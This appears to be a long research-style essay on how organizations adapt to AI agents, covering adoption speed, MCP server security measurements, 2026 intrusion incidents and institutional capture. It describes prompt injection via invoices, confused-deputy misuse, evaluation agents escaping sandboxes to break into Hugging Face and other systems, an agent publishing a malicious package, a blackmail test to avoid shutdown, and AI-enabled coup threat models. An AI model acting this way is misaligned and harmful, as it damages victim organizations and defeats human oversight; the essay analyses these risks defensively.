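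### Electricity in factories

The rule can't show how quickly organizations will respond to a change in costs. In Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent, the electrification of factories, the response took decades. Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879 and opened generating stations in New York and London by 1881. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

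A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. As History News Network explains, owners stacked the floors of the building around it, and belts carried the power to machines that all ran at the same speed. At first, many owners who adopted electricity only replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave a motor to each group of machines, and eventually to each machine.

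Motors on individual machines let owners arrange factories by the order of the work instead of the distance from the engine, and build lighter factories on one level. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machines. More importantly, it let factories produce more with the same labour and capital.

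An office that gives an agent its old four-sentence procedure and a clerk's login is like a factory that uses an electric motor to turn the old shafts. It may save some money, but the larger gains would come from reorganizing the work. David presented this history to economists in 1990, when many wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which made his comparison look prescient.

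The comparison with factories suggests that reorganization takes time, but it is weaker evidence that it takes forty years. A factory owner often had to wait until an old building wore out, whereas an office can replace a procedure in an afternoon. The pace in factories also depended on the labour market and the wider economy, which favoured new methods when American manufacturing productivity accelerated after the First World War. Offices do have constraints that are slow to change, such as union agreements, audit rules and decades-old ledgers, and some of these could last as long as a factory building.

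### Reengineering and its failures

In the 1990s, many companies tried to skip the gradual stage. Michael Hammer, an engineer and management consultant, argued in *Reengineering Work* (1990) that firms should design new processes from scratch instead of automating old ones. This approach became known as business process reengineering. One of Hammer's main examples was an accounts office.

Ford employed more than 500 people in its North American accounts payable department. They spent much of their time working out why an order, a delivery record and an invoice didn't match. Ford hoped to cut the staff by about a fifth with better computer systems. Then it learned that Mazda, a smaller company, managed with five people, and it abolished the invoice. The buyer entered each order in a database, a clerk at the loading dock checked the delivery against it, and if the two matched, the system issued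 payment automatically. Hammer reported a 75% reduction in staff.

Ford's new process removed many of the mismatches that had required judgement, so it needed much less knowledge of exceptions. This suggests that redesign can shrink the tacit-knowledge barrier faster than documentation can.

Most companies had less success. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), Hammer and James Champy estimated that 50% to 70% of reengineering projects failed to achieve the dramatic results their organizers wanted, though they called the estimate unscientific. That is a demanding standard, so some of these projects may still have been useful. But many employees came to see reengineering as another word for layoffs, and Hammer later admitted that he had paid too little attention to people.

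Organizations redesigning their work for agents could make the same mistake, with managers designing an elegant process that omits what staff had been quietly adding to the old one. Unlike Hammer's clients, they can test a new written procedure on last year's cases before anyone depends on it. The test would reveal a forgotten landlord if those cases include his invoices, but it wouldn't make employees less worried about their jobs.

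### The productivity J-curve

Even a successful reorganization can look like a failure at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a major new technology arrives, firms spend time and money on new processes, training and software. Official statistics largely miss these investments because they don't appear as finished products. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped path, growing too slowly at first and too quickly later, when the statistics count the benefits but not the investments that produced them.

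Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 invoices a month, or 100 each. For half a year, two of them write procedures while the other eight process 800 invoices a month. Measured productivity falls to 80 invoices per clerk, although nobody has become less efficient, because the measure doesn't count the procedures. If agents using these procedures then let the ten clerks handle 1,500 invoices a month, measured productivity rises to 150 per clerk, but some of that gain is due to work done in the earlier half-year.

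Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting hidden computer-related investments would raise the level of US productivity in 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. This estimate depends on their model, which infers the size of those investments partly from firms' stock-market values.

The J-curve is one explanation for McKinsey's finding that more large companies were scaling agents while the share reporting any profit from AI stayed the same. But a technology that never raised profits would produce the same pattern in its early years. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure the hidden work directly, for example by recording the hours staff spend writing and testing procedures, and then see whether the organizations that did the most of it later outperformed the others.

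### How fast will organizations adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slow because they believe that better models can't overcome most barriers to adoption. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own limit on speed:

1. Researchers develop a new capability.
2. Companies turn it into useful products.
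3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organizations, laws and institutions change to take advantage of them.

Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional change is harder to predict because many people may have to agree to it first. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems this causes. No improvement in radar or software would get the parties to act together.

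In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that adoption "happens at human speed". He contrasts the 40% of American adults who use generative AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in which people use it. He estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI raises output by about a quarter in the hours when people use it. Widespread use therefore does not necessarily mean deep change. The comparison is less informative about agents, which can work for hours unattended.

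Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back the technology itself, because developers have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet, and AI now has to learn by doing. He points to self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

The opposing view is that competition and AI-written documentation will shorten the lag. A company whose agents handle refunds at half the cost can lower its prices, and its rivals then have to adapt or lose customers. New companies have no old habits to codify and can design their work around agents from the start. AI also makes adapting easier because, unlike the electric motor in 1900, it can help with the redesign. A manager can ask a model to draft the procedures that its agents will follow. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the speed of diffusion,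 among other points.

The evidence for this view is mixed. Bandara and colleagues confirm that building has become cheaper, but they also find that most organizations are stuck between isolated tools and full use of agents, for reasons they call organizational, cultural and procedural. They add that rapid progress can cause delay, because firms hesitate to commit to a design that may soon be obsolete. The accounts office might reasonably put off a redesign this year if it expects next year's agents to need less of one.

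AI companies have begun to pay some of the cost themselves. According to the guide, OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even individual farmers, fit AI into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that the industry has accepted the need for slow, practical adoption. But these engineers may also remove the obstacles sooner.

Heavy use of chatbots, small early profits and a growing number of written procedures are compatible with both views, but the views differ in other predictions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a much better model will hardly change how fast organizations redesign their work. Two industries with equally good agents and documents will also redesign their work years apart if one of them needs new laws or the agreement of many separate bodies. The guide accepts part of this test. Its authors are developing a system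 to detect when agents become capable enough to transform real work, and they expect that moment to put much more strain on their claims about non-technical barriers.

If competition and easier documentation matter more, we should see the delay between a new capability and redesigned work shorten with each generation of models. Firms with many rivals should adapt before firms with few, and new companies built around agents should take business from older ones. We should also see organizations begin to document smaller tasks, like the refund procedure that is used 100 times a month and wasn't worth a person's time to write.

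Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their outlook with that of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency, but on the narrower question of pace, a mixture seems likely because competition is strong in some parts of the economy and absent from others. An online retailer that adapts late may lose its customers within a few years. A city accounts office has no competitor that could take over the city's bills, so it could keep its old procedure and staff for as long as the council pays for them.

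## Does opening tools to agents make an organization easier to misdirect or break into?

Opening tools to agents makes an organization easier to misdirect, because an agent can mistake text it reads for instructions and may have permissions that the person directing it lacks. The evidence on break-ins is less clear. Many organizations have put agent tools on the internet that anyone can use without logging in. But when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organizations' systems in 2026, they used leaked credentials, weak passwords and ordinary software flaws. No published account traces an entry to a tool that the victim had opened to agents.

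### Instructions hidden in an invoice

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for instructions. Suppose an accounts office receives an invoice with an instruction in small print to email the supplier register to a certain address. A clerk would find this very strange, but an agent receives the invoice and the office's payment procedure as text in the same context window. Developers train models to follow the procedure and not the invoice, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

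The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only look up orders cannot send the supplier register anywhere. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out in one agent. An agent that reads invoices, consults the supplier register and answers suppliers' email has all three, and the office would want it to do all of these jobs. The office could split the jobs between two agents, but the agent that writes the emails would then know less about the invoices.

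SecurityWeek reports that the security company Noma found a weakness of this kind in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies. The weakness could have exposed corporate data, and Google has confirmed and mitigated it. Security companies regularly demonstrate similar attacks on Claude and ChatGPT, though these demonstrations are not evidence that anyone has stolen data this way.

### Borrowed permissions

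An agent can also misuse its access even when nobody has tampered with what it reads. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of a file in that folder. The file held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

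An agent can easily become a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Suppose a city's agent can read the payroll because the finance director uses it to prepare budgets. A temporary clerk who isn't allowed to see salaries asks the agent what each department spends on staff, and the agent shows him a list of employees' names and salaries.

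The payroll server could prevent this by checking who is behind each request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a paper on this problem in MCP, finds that some servers make no such check. Many others check once, store the result and reuse it, so the director's approval on Monday morning could let the clerk's request through in the afternoon. A smaller number require a new approval when a different agent or caller appears. The paper contrasts MCP with Android, where the operating system controls every app's access to sensitive functions. The developers of each MCP server have to write their own rules.

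### Servers from strangers

A firm that installs someone else's MCP server has to trust whoever wrote it. The server can see whatever the agent sends it, and its tool descriptions go into the agent's context window, where they can carry a prompt injection. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which proposes a way to assess the risks of open-source servers, reviews an earlier study in which researchers built malicious servers for twelve categories of attack and found the servers easy to build and hard to detect.

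Those servers were demonstrations, but at least one real case exists. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a package that let agents send email had worked properly for several versions, then begun copying every message to the package's author. A firm that had carefully inspected an early version would have found nothing wrong.

### What measurements of MCP servers have found

The largest of the recent measurements is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The researchers used two search engines that catalogue devices on the internet and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They then sent each one the opening message of the protocol, and 7,973 replied as a working server would. These fell into three groups:

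| How the server checks who is calling | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.0% |

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate callers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account in another without handing over the password. The delay may partly explain the uneven results.

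When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that required no login, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one company had connected its customer records to an MCP server meant for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication. Anyone who could reach the server could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, and it now has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. They describe no theft, but this is a confirmed exposure at an ordinary organization, and it happened because someone opened a tool to agents.

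The researchers also examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many MCP servers let new AI applications register automatically, because they may have to work with applications their owners have never heard of. The most common kind of flaw, found in 96.6% of the servers tested, was a failure to check these registrations carefully enough. An attacker could, for example, register a program that sends the result of a login to his own address, and a user who approved the request would give him access to the account. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the flaws by hand but did not enter any real user's account.

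However, the figure of 119 out of 119 exaggerates the problem, because the researchers could test only servers that gave outsiders enough access to run the test. They began with 1,118 servers that offered automatic registration. Removing duplicates and servers that needed no login leaves 699. Strict company access controls blocked the researchers from 316 of these, or 45%. Those servers may have flaws too, but an attacker would first have to get past the same controls.

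Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, audited 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. He also found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% lacked OAuth, but only 41% had no authentication. More worryingly, the confirmed servers included 687 tools that can run commands on the server's own computer without access controls. About 42% of the servers disappeared within three days. Padilla, an independent researcher who used his own software, takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review, but many may also have been tests that someone switched off.

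Other researchers have collected previously reported flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and found that only 24 concerned the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation for other things. Most of the 24 are rated high or critical in severity. The common types let an attacker run commands on the server or read files outside the intended folder, both old problems in web software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gathers 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers. Neither collection can show what share of servers is unsafe, since people look hardest for flaws in popular software.

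Better tool descriptions, the remedy in that last title, have the same limit as a MUST in an SOP. A description may lead a model to use a tool carefully, but it doesn't restrict an attacker who calls the server directly.

### How agents entered outside organizations in 2026

The accounts of this year's intrusions by AI agents point to weaknesses other than the organizations' legibility to agents. This suggests that such legibility is not what makes an organization easy to break into.

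The best-documented incident began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks got onto the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent, and looked for solutions there. On 10 July one of them collected 14 credentials that users had left exposed in public. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents then exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software, which let them run commands on its servers.

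Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents had broken in, also traces the entry to a malicious dataset. Hugging Face may have offered tools to agents for other purposes, but neither account describes those tools as part of the intrusion. The intruders got in through a service that accepts files from the public, as the platform has to do.

In June another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had submitted instructions through the part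 of the portal that anyone can use to request reports, and that the server had run them. The agent needed no login. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions by its own models. Anthropic had told Claude in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, although one model continued after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the intrusions to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and "unauthenticated endpoints", which are addresses where a program accepts requests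 without checking who sent them. One of these endpoints could in principle have been an agent tool, but nothing in the report suggests it.

In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests run by the same outside firm. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it determined that the companies were real.

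An agent can therefore break into an organization that isn't legible to agents. The accounts don't completely rule out that agent tools contributed, partly because most of the companies are unnamed and outsiders can't check. They also provide little evidence of how often careless agent access leads to a break-in. These agents had other ways in, and the 3,233 servers that didn't require a login would have been easier to enter than Hugging Face was.

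Keeping systems hard for agents to use may offer little protection. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* cites a 2025 finding that old technology hampered important security controls in 59% of Australian government bodies. An intruder can exploit a flaw that the manufacturer no longer fixes, even in a 1998 ledger that a helpful agent may be unable to use because it lacks background knowledge about the records.

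### The tool that OpenAI opened

OpenAI was the one organization in these incidents that had opened an internal tool to the agents that attacked it. Its test agents were supposed to have no internet access but sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages and can download new ones.

Artifactory did have internet access, and the agents found a way to make it send requests for them, much as Hardy's user made the compiler write to the protected folder. They also used it to exchange messages by writing files that other agents could read, although the agents were supposed to work alone. By late June they had administrator access to it.

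OpenAI had opened a single tool for a sensible purpose, but the tool could do much more than the agents were allowed to do, and software flaws let the agents use those extra capabilities. A company that gives an agent a narrow task and a powerful tool should worry about the same risk, even if it has written down none of its procedures. Codifying what staff know does not by itself create this risk.

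### What documents offer an intruder

Clearly documented processes could help an intruder more after he gets in than before. Someone who steals a clerk's login and opens the accounts office's payment procedure learns that invoices above €5,000 need the team leader's approval, so he might submit one for €4,900. Without the document, he would have to work out the rule from past payments or trick an employee into explaining it.

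A good rule can still work when the intruder knows it. The same procedure requires the treasurer to call the supplier at the number on file if an invoice gives a new bank account. A fraudster who reads this learns which check he has to defeat, but the call still goes to the real supplier. Cryptographers have long designed codes assuming the enemy knows how they work, and an office that publishes its procedures to agents would do well to write them the same way.

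Errors in written instructions can also give attackers a way in. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup guide, which told new developers to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on a real public registry, expecting the company's computers to install it. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude obtained credentials from it and went further into that company's systems. The test doesn't show how often real guides contain such mistakes, but Ghimire and Damian found errors of this general type in context files.

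Documents can mislead intruders too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read ExploitGym's published description and code, and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they reached it by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have this requirement, but many agents that already had the answer kept attacking for days to meet it. The mismatch wasted their effort, but it also prolonged the attack.

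Some intruders bring their own instructions for AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up AI agents there with playbooks prepared in advance. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Stealing credentials from cloud systems takes little knowledge of the victim because the systems are much alike. Tricking a city into paying a false landlord takes more, and the city's own documents would help most with that kind of attack. None of the intrusions described here involved such an attempt, so the risk is plausible but untested.

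### Narrow tools as a defence

Opening a tool can also reduce exposure if it replaces something worse. Many offices would otherwise let an agent use a clerk's login, perhaps one that several people share. Suppose a false invoice misleads the accounts office's agent. The damage would depend on its access:

| Could the misled agent do this? | With a clerk's login | With only `find_order` and `schedule_payment` |
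|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes | No |
| Read the payroll, if the clerk can | Yes | No |
| Pay a genuine invoice too early | Yes | Yes |
| Act under the clerk's name in the records | Yes | No, if the agent has its own identity |

The narrow tools limit what the agent can do once it has been fooled, but they don't make it harder to fool. The limits hold only if the server enforces them and has no flaw like those in the CVE records. If the two tools ran on a server with full access to the ledger, an attacker who took over that server would have more power than the clerk.

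Records of each step make misuse easier to trace. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models refused to help at first because their safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigators' requests from an attacker's, so the company ran an open model on its own computers.

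A log helps only if somebody understands it and acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI adds that one of its teams had noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in July didn't know what the activity meant. What the first team had learned hadn't reached them.

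Victims often had no useful record or didn't look at it. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The Australian government hadn't noticed either, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), its investigation would examine why. In both cases the developer found the intrusion by searching its own agents' records, which a criminal running the same agent would not share. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

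### How organizations configure access

There is little evidence on how many organizations choose the safer arrangement. Strict controls are fairly common in one group of internet-facing servers, 316 of which denied access to Zhou and colleagues. LinkedIn records every use of its agent tools, but recording use does not limit it. But thousands of servers require no login, some tools run commands without access controls, and only a minority of servers were found to check which agent is calling.

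All the internet scans also miss servers inside private company networks. These networks keep out strangers scanning for open servers, but a false invoice can still get in, because the office has to accept invoices from outside and its agent has to read them.

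## Does an organization that runs on written procedures become easier to capture?

An organization that runs on written procedures probably becomes easier to capture if agents carry them out and few people remain who could refuse an order. Written procedures alone make less difference, because staff can still object to orders from whoever takes control. Written rules and records also help auditors and courts notice some kinds of capture. These claims rest mostly on argument. Nobody appears to have taken over an institution through its agents so far, though software suppliers have already restricted what their customers' agents may do.

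### A bureaucracy that works for anyone

The worry is older than AI. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber observed that a bureaucracy is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". A feudal lord's men were loyal to him personally, but modern officials are loyal to their office and its purposes, whoever is in charge. An occupying army therefore has to replace only the top officials. Weber also gives the example of Bismarck, who spent years making his ministers dependent on him and was surprised when they carried on as usual after he resigned.

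Scott gives a darker example in *Seeing Like a State*. In January 1941, Hans Böhmcker, the German representative in occupied Amsterdam, demanded an inventory of where the city's Jews lived. Twenty officials produced a first overview within ten days, according to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Mapping Modernity* (2023). The population register listed 85,897 Jews that May, and the city drew a map with one dot for every ten of them. Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* calls this "unambiguous official collaboration".

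Scott points out that the city could in principle have used the same information to feed the Jews instead of to help deport them. It's hard to tell how much the register mattered. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians usually count good population records as one of several causes of the difference.

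Weber thought obedience mattered more than documents. He considered it naive to hope that burning the files would free people, since officials and citizens would still follow the rules out of habit. Amsterdam fits this view, because people had to draw the map from the register. An AI agent, however, might both know what is in the files and obey instructions.

### Four kinds of capture

An institution could lose control of its decisions to four kinds of captor, if the last one counts as a captor at all. For a city government, they might look like this:

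- A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers and users didn't intend, directs the city's payments towards its own ends.
- A small group of people uses AI to take over. For example, a mayor who has lost an election has the agents continue to pay bills and issue permits on his orders.
- A supplier dictates terms because the city can't operate without its software.
- Nobody takes over, but people's influence drains away. Agents prepare every budget, and the councillors who vote on the budgets no longer understand them.

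The evidence that a misaligned AI could capture an organization comes mainly from tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the test shows that an AI system could use an organization's records to pressure the people who are supposed to control it.

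### The argument from insiders' cooperation

The main argument that codification makes capture easier has five steps:

1. Whoever runs an institution needs the cooperation of people inside it.
2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it or leak it.
3. Once the institution has codified its work, agents can do the work without them.
4. The agents carry out the instructions of whoever controls them.
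5. Control of the agents therefore becomes control of the institution.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, applies similar reasoning to whole countries. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it. The paper describes three ways very advanced AI could change this. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could make a system secretly loyal to someone, so that it passes every security test and later obeys that person. Or a few officials could have sole access to AI that is better than any person at planning, persuasion and hacking.

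Replacing staff with loyal AI is the closest of these to the argument about codification, but Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything. Such a system might work out an institution's procedures even if nobody had written them down. If so, codification would bring the danger forward to a time when agents still need written instructions, but it wouldn't be the underlying cause.

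A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup by people could also help a misaligned AI system take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to help them seize power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. An AI system with its own goals would then be in an excellent position to keep the power for itself. On this view, preventing human coups also closes off one route to AI takeover.

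### How often do insiders refuse?

If insiders nearly always obey, an institution loses little protection by replacing them. Amsterdam's officials and Bismarck's ministers obeyed, but some officials have resisted. Weber describes how Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Because those officials were protecting serfdom, the example also shows that insiders may use their power badly.

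Frederick depended on the same officials for his information. Weber compares any political leader facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, and he includes parliaments and voters among the dilettantes. A ruler in Frederick's position today could have an agent read the files and report which decrees the officials were ignoring. An elected council could supervise its staff this way, and a usurper could use the same method to find everyone who was stalling.

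A simple calculation shows what an institution might lose by employing fewer people. Suppose an illegal order requires the cooperation of 20 clerks, and each independently has a 5% chance of leaking it:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If agents replace 18 of the clerks, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Real clerks would not decide independently. They might all keep quiet out of fear, or all speak out once one of them does.

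Agents can refuse orders too, since developers train models to reject some harmful requests. But if one copy of a model accepts an order, the other copies probably will too, so an organization that replaces 20 clerks with 20 copies may have little more protection than one copy would give. A captor can also reword an order until the model accepts it, without the risk that a clerk who refused it will talk about it at home.

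On the other hand, a well-designed model might refuse more reliably than an employee who is afraid of losing their job. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build agents to obey the law even when the people directing them want otherwise. Step 4 of the argument therefore depends on how developers design agents. A captor who can retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one could still get around this protection.

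### Which insiders do agents replace?

Documentation makes individuals easier to replace. When a clerk refuses to pay a false invoice, her manager will struggle to replace her unless the office has a good manual that a temporary worker can follow.

Agents reduce the need for insiders further, but they don't eliminate it. Somebody has to administer the agents and their software, particular officials have to sign some decisions, and people still have to repair the buses. The staff's unwritten knowledge of rare emergencies would also protect the city for a while.

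The people who administer the agents gain power, much as the maintenance workers did in Crozier's tobacco factories. Suppose one of them changes the approval limit in the accounts office's payment procedure from €5,000 to €50,000. An agent applies the new limit to the next invoice without questioning it, whereas in the old office several clerks would have asked about the change and word of it would have spread through the building within hours.

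A captor who once needed 20 cooperative clerks might now need only the administrator and one official who can sign. If the payment software also enforces the approval limit in the written procedure, the captor also needs someone who can change the software. The number of accomplices needed therefore depends heavily on how the office divides its permissions.

### Does formal authority still bind?

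A captor who controls every agent in a city still has to deal with banks, courts and other governments. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. He gave up four days later, after many civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city. In the usual account, the central bank also refused to give him money without an authorized signature.

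The bank's officials could defend their refusal with a written rule, so formal procedures can protect an institution as well as expose it. But the protection depended on people who knew that Kapp was not the lawful chancellor. Payment software usually checks only whether a request carries a valid credential. Agents running the central bank might have paid Kapp if he had obtained the right official's login.

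A more recent dispute shows that courts can impose limits when insiders cannot. In January 2025, David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, refused to give members of the Department of Government Efficiency access to the system that makes most federal payments. The Treasury put him on leave, he retired, and his superiors soon granted access. After 19 states sued, a federal judge temporarily restricted that access on 8 February.

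The people seeking access were acting for an elected president, so this was a dispute over the limits of lawful authority and not a clear case of capture. Lebryk's refusal delayed them only briefly. The judge's order had more effect because Treasury officials still accepted that it bound them. An agent would need someone to tell it about the order and change its instructions to match.

### What can auditors and courts see?

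Weber also saw that rules and files could restrain people in power. In a bureaucracy, people can appeal a decision to a higher office, and in principle every official act has reasons that others can debate. Complete records from agents could make this kind of review much easier. If every payment above €5,000 needs an approval, an auditor with the log can check a year's payments in minutes. If the office allowed unwritten exceptions, she would have to ask the staff about each one and decide whether to believe them.

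This check works best against a captor who breaks the rules. After someone raises the limit to €50,000, a €40,000 payment without approval complies with the procedure. The auditor would also need a record of who changed the limit, when and why. A captor who can edit that record can hide the change, so the office should keep a copy where its agents and their administrators can't alter it.

Organizations may also refuse to share their records. Weber thought that bureaucracies naturally prefer a "poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament" and that few things matter more to them than official secrets. Whoever captured a city's agents would also prefer uninformed overseers and would probably cut off the auditors' access early, though that might at least alert the auditors.

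Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how records can help and how long that can take. From 2015, the government used automated calculations to claim debts from people who had received welfare payments. It averaged their yearly income and removed much of the checking that staff had previously done. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging was not lawful without new legislation, but the government continued until late 2019 and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

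Robodebt reduced the number of employees who could notice that a debt made no sense, although it wasn't a capture and didn't use AI agents. In 2023, a royal commission used documents, including the lawyers' warning, to establish who had known what. The records helped to assign responsibility, but they had not stopped the scheme while it was running.

### When suppliers set the terms

This kind of dependence is better documented than the other three because suppliers have restricted agents' access to customers' data in practice. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its workplace chat service. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the new terms prohibit outside software from exporting Slack data in bulk, keeping long-term copies or indexes of it, or using it in large language models. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks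 AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the restrictions apply even if the customer wants to allow these uses.

Salesforce said it wanted to protect customers' data, and Slack described the changes as clarifications. But Glean, which sells software that searches all of a company's systems at once, told customers that the changes would hamper their ability to use their own data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

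A company whose staff explain their decisions in Slack already had this knowledge in writing, but it could still find that its supplier decided which AI systems could make full use of it. Writing knowledge down makes it easier to share, but in many firms the written knowledge is stored on a system that another company owns.

In April 2026 the German software company SAP went further with a policy on its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use its software. Agents that plan and carry out a series of calls may use these APIs only through routes that SAP has endorsed (SAP, 2026).

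In a presentation to customers, SAP defended this as protection against a surge of automated traffic and "shadow agents" that evade security controls. It said customers can still use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed route. These routes use the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents work with one another. In an article it sponsored, SAP added that an outside agent uses both the customer's data and SAP's model of how orders, deliveries and accounts fit together. The company has refined that model over five decades and considers it proprietary.

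Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) is much more critical, although its title overstates the ban. An SAP executive told Techzine that companies must go through Joule, SAP's own AI assistant, for agentic uses. A customer's agent would then interpret a request and pass it to Joule, which would interpret it again, and this costs more and makes the result less predictable. SAP also has an MCP gateway for outside agents, but Techzine reports that it charges for each call and leaves out the business context that Joule can use.

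DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, acknowledges real security concerns but thinks the restrictions go beyond what is technically necessary. Its *New SAP API Policy* (2026) warns of higher costs and greater dependence, and says customers can't tell exactly which interfaces SAP's policy affects. DSAG understood that existing connections could continue but wanted this in writing.

ASUG, another association of SAP customers, reports that enforcement began on 9 June 2026. SAP's presentation shows that this first step concerned an older interface for copying data in bulk, and that customers could postpone it until the end of the year. This isn't evidence that SAP has cut off anyone's agents.

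Salesforce, meanwhile, opened its main platform to outside agents in April 2026 with more than 60 new MCP tools, and its competitor ServiceNow did something similar soon after. Vendors' policies can therefore become more open as well as more restrictive, and a customer that redesigns its work around a vendor's current terms takes a risk either way.

None of these suppliers has fully captured a customer. SAP can make it expensive for a city to use a particular agent, but it doesn't choose whom the city pays. It would gain that control only if the city also let SAP's own agents make those decisions and could no longer check the agents or do without them.

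### Does an open standard reduce dependence?

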